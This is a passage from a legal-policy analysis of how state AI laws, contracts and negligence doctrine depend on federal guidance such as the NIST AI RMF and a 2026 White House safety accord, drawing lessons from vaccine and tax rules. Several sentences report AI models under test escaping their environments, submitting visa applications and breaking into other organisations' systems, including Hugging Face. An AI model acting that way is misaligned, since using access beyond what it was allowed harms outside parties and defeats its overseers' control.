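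A new president can affect this kind of enforcement by choosing FTC commissioners with different priorities. State attorneys general don't answer to the president, so those in states such as California or Texas could still investigate or sue a company that relaxed its practices because federal enforcement had weakened.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House's later statement lists xAI under its parent, SpaceX. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, are not among the six.

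The Accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has companies that train and deploy frontier models set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The company should also ensure that its models don't hack into systems.
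2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The passage on hacking clearly stemmed from recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments.

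The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to some in a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five items from the White House's statement.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What the item leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
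| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and who sees the findings |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far off the timeline's dates can be |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Who decides whether the standards are high enough |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the meeting takes place |

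These dates improve on the 2023 commitments, which were often too vague for anyone to know when a company had kept them. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be specific and that the public be able to verify them. The deadlines make the commitments somewhat more specific but do little to help the public verify them. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced a roadmap, but won't necessarily learn what its auditor found.

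### Whether the Accord binds anyone

The Accord is not enforceable in itself. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The December dates did not change its status. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as still calling the Accord "nonbinding". Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC, which would be the natural federal agency to pursue a company for lying about its audits.

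The administration can still apply pressure. In October, the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's first "action" was prompted by an incident in which, a State Department spokesman said, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Companies that want government contracts and goodwill have reason to cooperate even where no law requires it. But this pressure lasts only as long as the administration chooses to apply it.

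A president who took office in January 2029 could end the Accord without rescinding it, by no longer holding the meetings. Whatever the companies had built by then, such as a safety team, a board committee and a contract with an auditor, could remain, because none of these needs the White House's support. But a company that wanted to save money could close the team and let the contract expire.

A law could make the measures last. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to write them into laws or regulations, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this reference vague. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Trump still opposes federal AI legislation, so a federal law based on the Accord looks unlikely soon.

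Companies can make the promises enforceable without waiting for Congress. If a large developer included the four layers in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to publish, the state could penalize the developer for failing to follow them. The duty would then depend on state law and the company's own framework, so it would remain even if the Accord ended.

### Internal policies

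A company that adopts the AI RMF as internal policy can usually abandon it just as freely. Managers can discipline employees who ignore the policy, and directors can question managers, but outsiders generally have no right to enforce it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause development if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 it removed that commitment and left the decision to its own discretion, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026). The commitment never depended on a federal document, so a company policy can weaken considerably without any change in federal policy.

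State law has made some of these policies enforceable. In the July 2026 version of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic separates its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary, from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other rules. Anthropic could be fined for breaking the framework, but would mainly face criticism for breaking the voluntary policy. The division is reasonable because companies should be free to aim higher than the law requires, but it also gives them a reason to keep their most ambitious promises out of the enforceable document. How seriously to take a company's promise to follow NIST therefore depends partly on which kind of document contains it.

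### A contract clause before and after a revision

Contracts are the most direct way to make a voluntary framework binding. Suppose a hospital hires a software company to provide an AI scheduling assistant for three years from January 2027. The contract contains this clause, and the words in parentheses appear only in the dated version:

*The vendor will keep its AI risk management program aligned with the NIST AI RMF (version 1.0, published January 26, 2023).*

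In March 2028, NIST publishes a revised edition. It no longer asks organizations to assess environmental impact, and it adds tests for AI agents.

| Issue | Dated clause | Undated clause |
|---|---|---|
| Must the vendor keep assessing environmental impact? | Yes | In dispute, and probably not if the clause means the current edition |
| Must the vendor add the agent tests? | No | In dispute, and probably yes if the clause means the current edition |
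| What if NIST later withdraws the framework? | The 2023 text still applies | The last edition probably applies, but the vendor can argue that nothing is left to align with |

Under the undated clause, the hospital would argue that a promise to "keep" a program aligned for three years suggests following the framework as it changes. The vendor would answer that it based its price on the text available when it signed, and that nobody agrees to unlimited extra work determined by NIST. Either side could win. A judge would look at the rest of the contract, perhaps the parties' earlier correspondence, and how they behaved after signing. If the vendor had sent the hospital a report based on the new edition and the hospital had accepted it, the vendor would struggle to argue later that only the old edition applied.

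Dynamic references in contracts do not raise the constitutional problem they raise in state law, because private parties may agree to follow someone else's future decisions. A borrower does this by accepting an interest rate that tracks a published index. If the hospital wants the current edition, it can ask for "the most recent edition" and give the vendor, say, six months to adjust after each revision.

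Dating the clause does not make "aligned" any less vague. Because the AI RMF sets no threshold for compliance, the vendor might satisfy the clause with a short memo that matches its existing practices to the framework's four functions. The hospital would do better to list the documents it expects to receive. A right to withhold payment or end the contract would also be more useful to the hospital than a right to sue, because it may have no loss to claim if the vendor skips an assessment and nothing goes wrong.

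A change of administration does not change the hospital's contract. A "compliance with applicable law" clause wouldn't release the vendor either, since the AI RMF was never law and rescinding it wouldn't make anything illegal. Federal contracts are different because the government is the customer. A new administration can leave the AI RMF out of new contracts, negotiate changes to existing ones, and often end a contract for its own convenience, provided it pays the contractor what it owes for the termination.

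### Voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care

A NIST document can be relevant in a lawsuit even if the company being sued never promised to follow it. Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused their injury. Federal guidance usually matters to whether the company took reasonable care.

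In many states, breaking a safety statute can establish a lack of care by itself. Departing from a voluntary guide does not, but courts commonly let the jury consider the departure as evidence. An expert witness introduces the guide, explains why people in the field rely on it and compares it with what the company did. The judge decides whether the evidence is relevant and reliable enough to admit, and the jury decides how much it proves. The company can also use expert testimony to show that it followed the guide.

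Courts treat industry practice in much the same way. "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Texas & Pacific Railway Co. v. Behymer* (1903), adding that the legal test remains reasonable prudence. In the classic example of the difference, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the federal appeals court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

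This use of a guide does not depend on whether it is still in force, because the guide serves to prove facts, such as that a risk was known in 2026 and that a precaution existed. Those facts would not change if NIST withdrew the guide in 2027. A guide published after the injury is usually much less useful to the injured person, since the company could not have read it in time.

The judge in *The T.J. Hooper*, Learned Hand, later expressed reasonable care as a comparison. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), he reasoned that a company is negligent if it omits a precaution when

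B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Where a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction.

Suppose a pharmacy chain's AI assistant answers questions about doses. Another round of testing would cost $200,000 and cut the chance of a serious error that year from 2% to 1%. Such an error would cause $50 million in harm. The testing would prevent an expected loss of 0.01 × $50 million, or $500,000, which is more than it costs, so skipping it is unreasonable. Now suppose NIST recommended this kind of test in a 2026 guide and deleted the recommendation in 2027. The deletion would change none of these numbers. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the probabilities so precisely, but the comparison shows why deleting the recommendation doesn't make it reasonable to skip the test.

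The deletion does help the company a little if the injury happens in 2028. Its lawyer can argue that even NIST no longer thought the test necessary. The injured person can respond by asking why NIST removed it. The deletion would be strong evidence for the company if NIST had found that the test didn't work, but very weak evidence about safety if the White House had told NIST to drop the subject, as it did with misinformation.

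### Where following a standard does not protect a company

Following a guide is a poor defense for a company that knew about a danger the guide didn't address. If the pharmacy's own staff had reported that the assistant sometimes recommended fatal doses, a jury would want to know what managers did about it, and completed NIST checklists would not show that. Real disputes may depend on similar evidence. In September 2026, as Basu recounts, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company, months before its models started breaking into other organizations' systems. If an injured party proved something like that in court, general compliance with a federal framework would probably not help the company much.

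A company can also lose because it refused a safer design. In many product liability cases, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. Suppose the pharmacy's engineers had proposed sending every question about doses to a human pharmacist, and managers had rejected it because it would slow the service. The AI RMF does not require that design, but the jury could still find that the company should have chosen it.

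Some courts don't let a company show that its product met a standard. Under strict product liability, the jury considers whether the product was defective, rather than whether its maker was careful. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the maker of a mobile scaffold after the trial judge had excluded evidence that the scaffold met industry and government standards. California, however, allows evidence of industry practice for some purposes, under *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018). An AI developer could also argue that its software is a service, to which product liability law doesn't apply.

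The AI RMF also has weaknesses as evidence for the injured person. A standard for ladders can specify how much weight a rung must hold, but the AI RMF mostly describes processes, such as documenting and measuring risks. The injured person may easily prove that a company skipped one of these processes but struggle to prove that the omission caused the injury. A missing risk assessment caused the injury only if the company would have found and fixed the problem by doing one.

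The Accord could become evidence in the same way, even though it has no legal force. Someone injured in 2027 might argue that six leading developers had agreed on the value of outside audits, and that a company without one was careless. The company would reply that a political pledge isn't a technical judgment about safety. If courts gave such pledges much weight, companies would have a good reason not to sign future ones.

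Courts do not yet appear to have settled how AI frameworks affect reasonable care. Duball notes that liability is hard to assess without concrete rules, and that Anthropic told prospective investors it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots. The class action against OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, may not settle the question. According to Duball, the complaint relies on a California law against unauthorized computer access, which a court can apply without deciding what a careful AI developer would have done.

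## Drafting methods that survive federal change, and their record in other fields

State AI rules are too new to show which wording survives federal change. Colorado repealed its duty tied to the AI RMF before it took effect, and the Texas safe harbor has applied for less than a year. Vaccine and tax rules are better evidence because states have tied both to federal sources for decades, and both sources changed within months of each other in 2025.

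### State vaccine rules and the federal committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts formed in 1964, recommends vaccines to the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Like the AI RMF, its recommendations are not binding by themselves. But nearly 600 statutes and regulations in 49 states, three territories and Washington, D.C. refer to the committee, according to *Impact of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices Recommendations on State Law* (2025), by the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO).

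Some of these references leave states much more freedom than others. Hawaii's health department "may adopt" ACIP's recommendations for schoolchildren, while New Mexico's school requirements had to "conform to" those of both ACIP and the American Academy of Pediatrics. Delaware requires insurers to cover routine vaccines that "have in effect a recommendation" from ACIP. Maine let pharmacists give adults any licensed vaccine recommended by ACIP "or successor organization". *States Seek Policy Guidance Beyond ACIP Vaccine Recommendations* (Baker-White, 2025) describes an Iowa law that mixes methods. Most childhood vaccinations follow the state health department's schedule, but meningococcal vaccination must follow ACIP's.

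States had a good reason to link pharmacists' powers to the committee. Brooklyn Morgan of the National Alliance of State Pharmacy Associations says in Scientific American's *What State-by-State Rules Mean for Your COVID Shot* that experts long saw this link as one of the best ways to keep those powers current with the science. Pharmacists could give a new vaccine as soon as the committee recommended it, without waiting for a legislature to act.

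### The pharmacy problem of September 2025

In 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of vaccines, replaced all 17 members of the committee. On August 27 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved updated COVID-19 vaccines for people aged 65 and over and for younger people at high risk. The committee was not due to vote on them until September 18.

That gap stopped pharmacists in 16 states from giving the new shots on their own authority, according to *Three states take steps to ensure COVID vaccine access*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center. Chain Drug Review reported that the pharmacy chain CVS required a prescription in 13 of those states and in Washington, D.C., and could not give the shots at all in Massachusetts, Nevada and New Mexico. The pharmacy rules failed because the committee hadn't voted yet, even though nobody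 had withdrawn the source they named. A rule that depends on a federal body's decision stops working when that decision is late.

Maine's phrase "or successor organization" didn't help, because the committee still existed under its old name, with new members. Maine was among the states where CVS required a prescription.

Pennsylvania's wording helped because its pharmacy regulation accepted guidelines from ACIP "or another competent authority approved by the Board", as quoted by Spotlight PA (2025). In early September, about a week after the FDA's decision, the State Board of Pharmacy voted to accept recommendations from three medical societies and the FDA, so Pennsylvanians no longer needed a prescription. Colorado and Massachusetts used standing orders, which work as a prescription for everyone eligible. Colorado's pharmacy board also issued emergency rules, and New York's governor signed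 an executive order, according to *Governors and state boards of pharmacy act in response to ACIP uncertainty* (2025), from the pharmacists' trade group NCPA.

Twenty-six states had moved by September 22 to let pharmacists give COVID-19 vaccines without a prescription, and 13 had moved to make insurers cover them, according to *Tracking State Actions on Vaccine Policy and Access* (2025) by KFF, a health policy research group. Scientific American later counted only seven states where pharmacists still needed the committee's approval. Governments rarely make repairs this fast, and most of the early ones came from boards, health departments and governors using powers they already had.

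### How legislatures rewrote the references

Legislatures were slower, although a few had started before the committee changed. By June 2025 Colorado had enacted a law that lets its insurance commissioner require insurers to follow ACIP's January 2025 recommendations if the committee's recommendations "are repealed, modified, or otherwise no longer in effect". Maryland tied insurance coverage to the recommendations in effect on December 31, 2024, but let pharmacists also follow later ones for new vaccines. California's AB 144 amended more than 25 statutes and uses the recommendations of January 1, 2025 as a baseline that the state health department can change.

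Between August 2025 and July 2026, state legislators considered 36 bills to loosen ties to the committee, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *2025/2026 State Legislative Sessions* (2026). Twenty-one kept the reference and added alternatives, ten deleted it, and five froze it at an earlier date. Two of the five also allowed later additions. Fourteen such bills became law, in 11 states and Washington, D.C. Legislators evidently preferred to add sources rather than freeze one, probably because a frozen schedule can't include next year's vaccines.

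New Mexico's school vaccine rule shows the danger of requiring two standards at once. It worked while ACIP and the American Academy of Pediatrics agreed, but no schedule can conform to both when they disagree. Colorado's AI defense, which required compliance with both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, could have had the same problem. New Mexico's legislature dropped ACIP, kept the Academy and added the state health department, but only until July 1, 2026, when the old wording was to return. It had to pass another law in 2026 to prevent that. An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a rule, but it is risky if the flawed version returns by default.

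In April 2026, 39 of 51 jurisdictions still tied private insurance coverage to the committee's current recommendations, according to KFF's *State Requirements for Private Insurance Coverage of Vaccines* (2026). Colorado was among them, which suggests a weakness in its fallback clause. The commissioner "may" use the fallback, so the clause changes nothing until the commissioner acts.

Patients in those places lost less than one might expect, because insurers and the federal government made coverage commitments tied to fixed dates. According to KFF's *Recent Changes in Federal Vaccine Recommendations*, insurers volunteered to cover every vaccine that ACIP recommended as of September 1, 2025, through the end of 2026. When the CDC cut its childhood schedule on January 5, 2026, Kennedy's department promised continued coverage of everything recommended as of December 31, 2025, according to the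 UNC School of Government's *Recent Changes to Federal Vaccine Policy*. The pharmacy rules are therefore much stronger evidence of harm from a dynamic reference than the insurance rules are.

The cuts begun in 2025 had reduced the number of routine childhood vaccines from 13 to 7, according to KFF's *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (2026). On March 16 a federal judge blocked the January cut, set aside the new committee's votes and barred 13 of its members from serving, according to Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The administration appealed only the ruling on the members. By early October the committee had canceled two meetings, and the government's lawyers said it lacked the quorum to recommend flu shots. A state that followed the federal schedule automatically would have changed its rules in January and back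 again in March. A state that still needed the committee to approve each new shot could again be left waiting.

### Why school requirements barely moved

School vaccine requirements held up best. Every state has its own list of required vaccines, set by its legislature or a state agency. North Carolina's requirements, for example, did not change when the federal schedule did. In August 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking states to consider updating their school vaccine laws. Later that month, KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026) found that no state had changed its policy to match.

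That stability also makes states slower to adopt better federal advice. *School Entry Vaccine Policies*, a legal review, found that after ACIP recommended two vaccines for adolescents, states took an average of almost 5 years to require the tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough booster and 9.6 years to require the first meningococcal dose. Drafting can't explain all of this delay, since a school mandate is politically harder than a recommendation and some states never wanted one, but a delay of several years would make an AI standard nearly useless.

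Careful drafting can't give a state authority it lacks. States can't regulate the benefits of employers' self-insured health plans, which cover 57% of people with employer-sponsored insurance, so no state's rewritten law applied to them. Better wording also wouldn't save a state AI law that Congress had preempted.

### Two ways of following the federal tax code

Tax law offers the clearest comparison of dynamic and static references because states have used both for the same source, the federal Internal Revenue Code. Most states start from the code when they calculate income tax. States with "rolling conformity" adopt federal changes automatically, and states with "static conformity" adopt the code as of a fixed date. When Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in July 2025, 20 states and Washington, D.C. had rolling conformity for personal income tax and 17 had static conformity,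 according to the Tax Foundation, a research group. For corporate income tax, 26 states and D.C. had rolling conformity and 18 had static conformity.

The act affected rolling states first. It let companies deduct the full cost of equipment at once, retroactively covering equipment they had begun using after January 19, 2025, so companies cut their estimated tax payments. In Alabama, a rolling state, the retroactive changes "wiped out" corporate income tax revenue for a couple of months before legislators could respond, the tax lawyer Bruce Ely said at a webinar reported by Bloomberg Tax.

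Delaware, Illinois, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island were the only states to pass laws in 2025 to separate from parts of the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *More States Expected to Decouple From Trump’s Tax-Cutting Agenda* (2026). All five had rolling conformity for corporate tax. Michigan kept the new breaks for tips and overtime but rejected several for business. Nearly two dozen other states were considering their options by January 2026.

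Static states could take longer because their law didn't change until they acted. In 2026 Indiana moved its conformity date to January 1, Ohio to March 5 and Minnesota to May 1, and each left out federal provisions it did not want, according to CSG Midwest's *Conform or decouple?* (2026). North Carolina first told taxpayers that its old date still applied, then updated it and rejected the new deduction for research costs.

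A static reference doesn't guarantee that the legislature stays in control. The fixed date can also become so old that officials work around it. Texas still uses a 2007 version of the federal code, but its comptroller issued a memo applying current federal rules wherever state law does not separately address the code, in effect giving companies the new deductions. In Arizona, Governor Katie Hobbs ordered tax forms to reflect federal changes before the legislature had adopted any, so taxpayers had to choose between following the forms and following the statute.

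Both groups eventually went through the federal act and chose the provisions they wanted, but they differed in what happened while they were deciding. Carl Davis of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy prefers static conformity because it keeps lawmakers from adopting changes "without knowing about it or thinking about it or voting on it". The Tax Foundation prefers that states stay current and reject individual provisions, since taxpayers can then copy figures from their federal forms and states can rely on federal rulings and audits. Davis's argument seems stronger for AI, because a company gains little from having its state duties match a voluntary guide that no federal agency enforces.

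Maryland combines the two methods. It follows the federal tax code automatically, but a change that would affect state revenue by $5 million or more in a year does not apply for that tax year, which gives legislators time to decide whether to adopt it. In January 2026 the state's comptroller reported that three provisions of the act had passed that threshold. This would be a good model for AI rules if they had an equivalent threshold. A state could, for instance, delay adopting any new edition of the NIST framework that removes a numbered outcome until a state official has reviewed it.

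### A tax that changed its name

The 2025 act also revised and renamed the federal tax on part of American companies' foreign profits. "Global intangible low-taxed income" became "net CFC-tested income", but the tax remained in section 951A of the code. Iowa, Kansas, New Hampshire and Tennessee had excluded the old category from state tax by name. Walczak writes in *Some States Will Tax NCTI Despite Prior Votes to Exempt International Income* that they are now likely to tax the new one because they did not cite the section number.

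Citing a document by number is less reliable for NIST documents because NIST can change the numbers. It gave its catalog of attacks on machine learning a new number after the Super Intelligence order, and it could do the same to the AI RMF. The most stable identifier for the framework is the law that requires NIST to maintain it, section 278h-1 of title 15, which only Congress can renumber. No such law covers the Generative AI Profile, so a drafter would have to identify it by describing its subject.

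### California's attempt to freeze federal protections

In 2019 California's legislature passed a much broader static reference, Senate Bill 1, by Senate leader Toni Atkins. If federal officials weakened environmental or labor standards, the bill would have kept the versions in force on January 19, 2017, the day before Trump first took office, as minimum standards for the state. It covered air, water, endangered species and workers' rights.

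Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He shared its aim of resisting Trump's changes but said it gave the state no new authority to do so and would limit the state's ability to use the best available science. The objection about science mainly concerned endangered species. Water agencies feared that the bill would lock in old federal rules on how much water they could pump from the Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta, even if researchers had since learned more about the fish those rules protected.

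Since the bill never became law, it provides no evidence of whether a floor of this kind works. Newsom's first objection applies less to AI, because California's environmental agencies could already write rules stricter than the federal ones, whereas few states have an agency with general power over AI. The objection about science applies more strongly, because AI changes faster than river ecology. Atkins's bill would have expired on January 20, 2025, presumably to cover a possible second consecutive Trump term. Trump lost in 2020, so his second term began on that date and the bill would not have covered it.

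### How long executive orders last

A drafter also has to judge how long the federal source is likely to last. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower used survival analysis to relate the lifespans of executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013 to their traits at signing and to later political conditions. Orders were more vulnerable when the sitting president was ideologically further from the president who had issued them.

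EO 14110 fits that pattern. A president from the other party revoked it on his first day in office, less than 15 months after it was signed. The study's data stop before Biden and Trump revoked large batches of orders at the start of their terms in 2021 and 2025, so its estimates may overstate how long a partisan order signed today will last. A state that cited EO 14110 in May 2024 was relying on an order whose survival depended on an election six months later.

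Avoiding references to executive orders isn't enough. ACIP was 61 years old when Kennedy replaced its members, and no one had to revoke anything to change its advice.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Vaccine and tax rules had been in force for years, so people noticed at once when a reference failed. Pharmacies turned customers away, and revenue departments saw receipts fall. By contrast, few job applicants would notice if NIST dropped a recommended bias test.

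States also had agencies ready to respond to federal changes. Pennsylvania's pharmacy board could meet within days, and Maryland's comptroller already had staff to estimate the effect of each change. No comparable body runs the Texas safe harbor or Montana's duty to consider the AI RMF. Officials in those states would have to notice a change and then persuade the legislature to act. Neither legislature has a regular session in even-numbered years.

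Legislators writing vaccine laws could also turn to substitutes that doctors already trusted. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes a complete schedule, and the American College of Physicians' *Expanded Vaccine Recommendation and Administration Authorization Act* is a model bill for states to copy. AI has ISO/IEC 42001, but ISO sells its standards, and this one describes how an organization should manage AI without setting a threshold that the system must meet. Freezing the AI RMF also fixes less in place than freezing a vaccine schedule, because the schedule specifies exact doses and ages while the RMF offers flexible advice.

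Politics may matter more than drafting methods. Democrats governed 23 of the 26 states that had widened pharmacy access by September 2025, and they were resisting a Republican administration. Texas and Montana, which have the AI laws most exposed to a NIST revision, have Republican governors and legislatures. They may welcome the deletions the White House wants, in which case the dynamic references in their laws would work as they hoped.

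Finally, the federal government may try to take AI regulation away from the states, which it did not do with vaccine requirements or income tax. States might also find it harder to fight a change to the source in court. In September 2026 a federal judge let a group of states challenge the vaccine cuts, partly because the cuts could burden them with adjusting their laws, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*. A state could claim the same burden after a NIST revision, but Congress told NIST to revise its framework, so the state would struggle to show that the revision was illegal.

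### Eight drafting methods

Writing the federal text into state law gives the most protection. School vaccine lists and the computation threshold in the frontier AI laws outlasted federal changes because the states had their own copies. The method suits short, definite content such as a number or a definition, but it is a poor way to adopt the whole AI RMF, whose suggestions would be awkward as legal requirements.

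Citing a dated version of a federal framework usually has the same legal effect as copying its text. But the cited version becomes outdated, and the 2007 date in Texas's tax law shows how long a legislature can go without updating it.

The words "or successor" solve the narrow problem of a new name or a reorganized agency. They would have helped a law that cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which has since been renamed. They don't help when the source disappears without a replacement, or when it keeps its name but changes its guidance, as ACIP did. A drafter who uses the phrase should apply it to the document as well as the agency.

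A rule that lists alternative standards keeps working if one source fails. Legislators chose this method most often for vaccine laws. The list must join the standards with "or". It also needs a minimum level of protection, such as Colorado's "substantially equivalent" test, or companies will choose the weakest standard.

Designation by a state official was the fastest method in 2025, when Pennsylvania's board approved new authorities within days. The frontier AI laws use it for federal incident-reporting standards. This method lets an official decide how the state rule responds to a federal change, but that official can be slow, understaffed or opposed to the law.

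A fallback clause names what applies if the source is withdrawn. Colorado's vaccine clause is well drafted in one respect, because it covers recommendations that federal officials have "modified" as well as those they have repealed. A fallback that covered only repeal would not help with NIST's revision of the AI RMF, since the framework will still exist. A fallback should also take effect automatically, or at least by a deadline, instead of leaving the choice to an official.

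A state should keep an archived copy of the text behind any dated reference, because federal web pages can change or disappear and a copy is inexpensive to keep. It can republish NIST's work freely because federal publications are not under copyright in the United States, but it would need ISO's permission to post ISO/IEC 42001. Archiving only preserves the text, so a separate provision has to give it legal force.

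A scheduled review catches neglect, such as Washington's link to an outdated NIST draft. Reviewing the rules every year and also whenever the federal framework changes would be more useful.

| Method | Rescission | Revision | Renaming | Preemption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text written out | Rule unaffected | Rule unaffected, but may become outdated | Rule unaffected | No protection | Expertise to write it, and a new law for each update |
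| Dated version | Very likely unaffected | Same as above | Unaffected if people can find the old text | No protection | Text ages |
| "Or successor" | Helps only if there is a replacement | Adopts the new text, even if weaker | Follows the new name | No protection | State gives up control, and a court may object |
| List of alternatives | Other standards remain | Weakened source may still count | Other standards remain | No protection | Companies may pick the easiest |
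| Designation by an official | Official can choose another source | Official can accept or reject it | Official can confirm the match | May help against a claim of implied preemption | Staff, delay and dependence on one office |
| Fallback | Restores a named text | Works only if the trigger includes changes | Rarely needed | No protection | Disputes about whether the trigger occurred |
| Archived copy | Keeps the words available | Keeps the old edition available | Helps readers match the documents | No protection | Very small |
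| Scheduled review | Detects the problem late | Detects the problem late | Detects the problem late | Can prompt a rewrite, if federal law allows one | Staff time |

No single method handles the first three events well while also keeping the rule current. But several of them fit together in a few sentences. A state that wanted to rely on the AI RMF could write:

*"The framework" means the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, version 1.0, published January 26, 2023. The department shall keep a copy on its website. The department may by rule adopt a later edition that NIST publishes under 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, whatever its title, if the department finds that it protects the public at least as well. The department shall review the framework each January, and within 90 days after NIST revises or withdraws it.*

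If NIST withdrew the framework, companies would keep following the 2023 text. If NIST published a "Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework" without the environmental assessment, the department would have 90 days to review it. The department could reject the new edition, or adopt it if new tests for AI agents outweighed the deletion. The clause also gives the department the clear grant of power that *Roberts* calls for.

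How well the clause works depends on the department. A department with no AI staff would probably leave the 2023 edition in place for years, and a director who opposed the law could approve a weak edition and call it equivalent. The legislature could reduce the second risk by requiring the department to publish its reasons and letting people challenge the finding in court. It would still have to define compliance separately.
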